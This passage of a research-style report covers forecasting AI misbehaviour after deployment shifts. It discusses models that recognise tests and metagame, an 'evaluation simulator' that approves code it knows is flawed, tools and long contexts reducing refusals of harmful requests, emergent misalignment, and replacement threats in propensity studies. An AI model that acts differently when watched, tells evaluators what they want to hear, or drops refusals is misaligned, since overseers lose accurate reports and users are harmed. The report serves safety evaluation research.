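A replay would also be misleading if the model recognized it as a test and behaved differently. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

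| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Alignment tests | about 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Ability tests | 99–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

By all three measures, the simulation resembled real use far more than the other tests did. The first measure shows only that a copy reading the whole conversation could not tell the difference, and the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. But this is good evidence that the replayed conversations contain few of the usual signs of a test, such as exam-style questions.

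Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that do a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could rank models even though they mispredicted how often models would respect warnings.

### Next replies in familiar traffic

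Deployment Simulation is the only one of the three methods that researchers have checked against real users, but the check covered only single replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, without file attachments, business accounts or coding agents. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying one reply would probably also miss the kind of persistence in long tasks that OpenAI's earlier evaluations missed. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would remain accurate if a model suddenly gained new tools or permissions.

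Suppose the company replays 10,000 old complaints to the support assistant with a simulated version of its new refund tool. Invalid claims make up 2 percent of the complaints, and the assistant pays every one. The company would discover the problem from the replay and forecast wrong refunds in 2 percent of conversations. But the old customers were writing to an assistant that could not pay them. Once customers learn that the new one can, invalid claims might rise to 20 percent, and the rate of wrong refunds would be ten times the forecast even though the simulation reproduced the assistant's behavior perfectly.

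## Which shifts can be foreseen

A shift can be foreseeable in four different senses:

- *Occurrence*: developers know that the shift will happen.
- *Reproduction*: testers can create it before release.
- *Proxy*: developers know which wrong goal the model has probably learned.
- *Size*: developers can estimate how often the model will fail and how much harm will follow.

The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. The support company knows when it will add a refund tool, can test the tool on old complaints, and may guess that its assistant has learned to make customers sound satisfied. It could still underestimate the number of wrong refunds tenfold if customers start making more invalid claims. Conversely, OpenAI can estimate how often a model misbehaves by replaying old conversations, without identifying any proxy.

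The table applies the four questions to the six shifts.

| Shift | Occurrence | Reproduction | Proxy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar settings | Certain, but not which ones | Only for settings that someone thinks of | Rarely known | Only for uses close to current ones |
| New tools | Known for a company's own tools, less so for others' | Good for its own tools, poor for others' | Sometimes known | Rough |
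| Longer tasks | Known | Limited by time | One good candidate | Poor beyond the tested length |
| Real consequences | Certain | Partial | Often easy to guess | Poor, especially for harm |
| Users who search for failures | Certain | The search, but not every input | Sometimes known | A lower bound |
| Strong optimization | Under the developers' control | Good | The metric is known, its errors less so | Good after measurement, poor before |

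### Changes that developers plan

A company chooses when to add its own tools, so it can test them first. Tools from other companies are harder to reproduce, because their owners can change them after release. Williams and colleagues list new third-party tools among the changes that could make their forecasts less accurate. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of tools, and an agent with 20 tools can use three different ones in 6,840 sequences. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that the safety of such an agent depends on how calls combine across tools and steps, since one bad result can enter the agent's context and affect later calls.

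Giving a model a harmless tool can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and a company that asks only what damage the tool could do would miss this shift. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models that handle images four ordinary tools for zooming in, labeling objects, reading text and running code on the image. They then sent harmful requests, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. For every model, the rate of failure to refuse was 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points higher with the tools than without them. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate was almost the same (34.0 and 34.2 percent for the two versions), so the effect did not come from anything the zoom revealed.

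Developers can also foresee that models will be given longer tasks. If the trend METR measured continues, models will manage tasks about ten times longer in a year. But testing an agent on a task that takes a person a month may take weeks, even if the agent works faster. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of runs fail, a developer needs about 300 runs without a failure. The runs can happen at the same time, but someone has to review them all. "Finish the task" is the obvious proxy to test for, although it explained only some of the failures in long runs.

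With strong optimization, developers can be confident that the highest-scoring outputs will, on average, be worse than their scores suggest. True quality may also fall, but this is harder to predict because it depends on whether the scores' errors are heavy-tailed or related to quality.

The point where quality starts to fall is very hard to guess. In Gao and colleagues' curve for picking the best of n drafts, the gain peaks at a distance of a/(2b) from the starting model. The table keeps a at 1 and varies b.

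| b | Distance at the peak | Drafts at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | about 12 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | about 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 5 | about 200 billion |

A developer whose estimate of b is off by a factor of two could therefore misjudge the safe number of drafts by a factor of more than 100 million. Measurement helps a great deal, though, because the curve still held for far more drafts than Gao and colleagues used to choose it.

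### Changes that come from outside

People will search for failures in any widely used model. Testers can't list the inputs those people will try, but they can run a search of their own. The success rate of that search is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because a better attacker may find more failures. The Go program KataGo has trouble with rings of stones, a weakness that apparently nobody exploited for years. Its case shows how little developers may know about a model's failures before such a search.

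The real consequences of an action depend on how often it happens and how much harm it does. Simulations are getting better at predicting the frequency. OpenAI's simulated tools became realistic enough that an AI judge could barely tell them from real ones. But the same command does more damage on a server that runs a hospital than on one that publishes statistics, and testing the model gives no information about the servers it will reach. The proxy goal is easier to foresee here than the harm, because "obtain the data" is a natural guess for any agent rewarded for correct figures.

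New uses are the least predictable. Developers know that people will find some, but not which, so they can't test them in advance, identify a candidate proxy or estimate a misbehavior rate. Familiar products also change a surprising amount. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehavior rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI was updating system prompts during those weeks, which may account for some of the variation.

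Old data retains some value as use changes. Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two recent models would misbehave more, and they were right in 64 percent of comparisons, which is better than chance. But these were still chats with an assistant, so they provide little evidence about different uses, such as an agent that runs a laboratory.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million, so Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the excess. If all such failures occur in the riskiest 1 percent of conversations, the rate within that group is 1 in 100,000. A million replays from that group would produce about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the overall rate. This works only if developers can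 recognize the risky group and old conversations contain the situation that causes the failure.

An agent could also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help, so developers would not have to predict each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that do this and receive a penalty for each question. They suggest that such methods may be necessary if no situation available before release distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal.

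### What past behavior can rule out

Suppose that developers have a complete record of a model's behavior in training and know exactly what it wants. They may still be unable to predict what it will do after a shift. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this and calculate how much the record can reveal. Their main results rest on four assumptions:

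1. The system acts as if it has a *causal world model*, a set of equations for how each thing in its environment affects the others.
2. The system is *grounded*, meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment.
3. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
4. Observers can see that utility in the data.

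These assumptions are generous because they exclude incompetence and hidden goals. Observers still don't know which world model the system has, because different models can fit the same data.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is in one of two states. In training, 40 of every 100 patients are in state 1. Treatment B works for all 40 and treatment A for 20. Among the other 60, each treatment works for 20. Now suppose a second drug puts every patient's blood pressure into state 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data perfectly:

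| World model | A works for | B works for | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | B |
| Second | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | A |

The two models differ over the 60 patients whose blood pressure would not naturally have been in state 1. Among the other 40, B works for 20 more patients than A in the record. Among the 60, B could work for up to 60 more patients than A or up to 60 fewer. B's total advantage is therefore between −40 and +80 patients, so observers cannot rule out either treatment.

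Observers could predict the AI's choice if state 1 had been more common in training. Suppose 80 of 100 training patients had been in state 1, with the same success rates. B would then be ahead by 40 successes among those patients and behind by at most 20 among the rest, so the AI would certainly choose B. In this example, observers can be certain of this only if state 1 covers more than two thirds of training patients. Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* if observers can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one.

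Observing the system in several environments narrows the range further if the system is grounded in all of them. But if the system learns only that something about the patients has changed, but not how, observers cannot rule out any decision, and B's advantage could be anything from −100 to +100 regardless of the training record. Data on the new patients helps somewhat. If observers and the AI both have data showing that 90 percent of an older population is in state 1, B's advantage for patients in that state is at least −55 per 100.

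Prediction is even harder when the proxy is hidden, as when the AI has learned its own measure of health instead of the one in the data. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, observers can infer nothing about the AI's choices after a shift. If the AI's measure indicates health in at least 90 percent of the cases where the real one does, B's advantage by the AI's measure lies between −64 and +82 when the second drug is in use. This range is wider than before but still excludes some values.

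These results support the order in the table. A planned change resembles the second drug because developers can specify what will differ, while an entirely new use resembles the unspecified change. The theorems apply less well to new tools, because they compare decisions whose effects the system has already learned, and a refund tool adds a decision that was absent from training.

The ranges are also worst cases, since they include every world model that fits the data. But real networks learn some solutions more readily than others, and Brown and Young used such tendencies to predict the preferences of their maze agents. The theorems limit what developers can infer from behavior alone, so those who also know how a system learned, or can examine its internals, may predict more. Bellot and colleagues see their results as a reason to study systems' world models directly.

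### The truth or what an evaluator would say

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider how to train a model to answer honestly when it may know things its developers cannot check. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the model's own world model.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose it sees 10,000 pieces, all simple enough that the engineer labels every one correctly. A model that reports whether the code is correct earns full reward. So does a model that predicts what the engineer would say, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*. After release, both models receive code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the flaw if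 it finds it, while the evaluation simulator approves the code even if it finds the flaw.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable model over another may produce the evaluation simulator. Adding more correct labels of the same kind doesn't help, since both models' outputs match all of them.

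The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves a certain kind of flawed code 50 times among the 10,000. The honest model can match at most 9,950 labels, while the evaluation simulator can match all 10,000. Only an evaluation simulator can then earn the highest possible reward, whereas without these mistakes the two models could tie and training might produce either one.

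Minimax regret does not avoid the problem, because it requires a correct reward in the situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and here the engineer mislabels those situations.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for the main theorem, which shows only that no such method can guarantee honesty. Like the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't determine whether honest reporting is easier or harder to learn than a detailed simulation of an engineer. It also covers only feedback on behavior. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

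Developers can sometimes name a proxy goal in advance without being able to tell whether a model has learned it. "Say what the evaluator would say" is a plausible proxy for almost any model that people grade. A test can detect it only if the testers know the correct answer to a question that the evaluator would get wrong, for example because the question is about a flaw they planted themselves.

### Several shifts at once

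Suppose the support company caps each refund at $20. It tests the refund tool in single conversations, where the cap prevents large mistakes. It also tests the assistant on work that lasts for weeks, but without the refund tool. The assistant does well in both tests. After release, it has the tool and weeks to use it, and it pays an invalid $200 claim in ten refunds of $20. Neither test could have revealed this failure, because it only happens when the assistant has both the tool and the extra time.

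To detect such an *interaction*, testers need four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Suppose the failure rates are 1 percent with neither, 2 percent with the tool and 3 percent with long tasks. If the two effects are independent, the odds multiply, and the rate with both should be about 6 percent. A rate of 30 percent would mean that each change increases the other's effect.

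Large experiments do not always test for interactions between features. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, independently varied 12 features of simulated workplaces, including threats to the AI, conflicts between its goals and people's, and irrelevant filler text. The study collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Its main formula multiplies the odds for each feature, so it assumes that a threat has the same effect whether or not goals conflict. Because the features varied independently, the data can be searched for interactions, but this formula cannot reveal them.

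The best evidence on tools and length together comes from Takehi and colleagues. For requests that each model had refused without tools, they counted the calls it made when it had tools. The failure rate was close to zero with no calls and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer made the models refuse more often, which suggests that the harmful request loses influence as tool results accumulate. The repetition experiment is better evidence than the call counts because the researchers controlled the repetition, whereas the models chose how many calls to make, and a model already inclined to help may have made more.

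Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four agents harmful tasks that required tools and varied the context length by adding up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated material. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and refused far less often as the context grew, while GPT-5's rate stayed high. A developer could not have used the change in one model to predict even the direction of the change in another.

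The agents also became less competent. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok's fell to zero. Some of the new refusals may therefore result from confusion, and an agent that stops refusing but can no longer use its tools is not very dangerous. Neither study included long conversations without tools, so the results don't distinguish an interaction between length and tool use from the effect of length alone.

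Research on image recognition has tested combinations of shifts more thoroughly. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on real data, includes satellite images from different regions and years. Accuracy differed between regions only when the images also came from a later period. In a set of Amazon reviews, however, a second shift did not widen the gap between groups. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models and found that combined shifts usually did more damage than single ones, though when one shift was much harder than the others, it accounted for most of the damage. They also found that methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others.

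If agents behave the same way, testers could start with the hardest shift and add the others to it. That would save a lot of work compared with testing all 57 combinations of two or more of the six shifts. But an image classifier cannot combine a tool with extra time to carry out a plan, so the worst interactions between shifts in agents may have no equivalent in this research.

### Warnings before the event

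Some researchers object that these failures were foreseeable because people had described them years earlier. The record partly supports them. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Paul Christiano distinguished between systems that stop working in a new situation and systems that competently pursue the wrong objective in 2018, four years before the coin experiment. In 2021, five years before Friedl and colleagues' proof, Christiano and two colleagues informally described the evaluation simulator, which they called the "human simulator".

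An explanation broad enough to fit every case cannot predict the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* correctly states that a model may draw incorrect general lessons from its training data and that developers cannot fully predict what a model will do. The first statement applies equally well to a game agent that ignores a coin and a chatbot that rejects a correct sum, but nobody could have used it to work out which model would fail in either way, or how often.

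A general warning is still useful for designing tests. For example, anyone who suspects that an agent has learned "finish the task" has a reason to test how it responds to an obstacle. Such a test might have revealed the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model earlier.

Predictions recorded in advance are better evidence of foresight than explanations given afterwards, but few exist. One case concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Some of these models encouraged users to harm themselves or said that AI should enslave people. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers who discovered the effect surveyed experts before publishing it, and that the experts found it highly unexpected. Afterwards, it was easy to say that the models had learned an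 incorrect general lesson from their training data. The survey doesn't measure how well experts predict overall, since researchers are more likely to run one when a result has already surprised them.

Before examining GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI recorded a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. Their audit found none. This was a fairly safe prediction, because calculator hacking was the only significant new kind they knew of from earlier releases. The results did not support another of their recorded predictions, that the simulation would be more accurate than a forecast of no change.

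Järviniemi and colleagues tested a prediction of the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that capable agents with many different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as their own survival. If the thesis is right, a model should misbehave more when misbehavior would serve its goals. Their preregistered study compared six features that affect whether misbehavior would serve a model's goals, such as a threat of replacement, with six that do not, such as instructions about how to reason. The two groups explained the models' behavior about equally well. Overall, the first group's influence did not grow with model capability, although more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts.

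The thesis therefore identified some real influences on behavior, but it would have been a poor predictor of how often the models misbehaved. The researchers typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of the scenarios and had to change them to produce enough of it to study, so the resulting rates provide little evidence about rates in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues focus instead on how much each feature changes the odds of misbehavior, mainly because these changes help distinguish between possible explanations for it.
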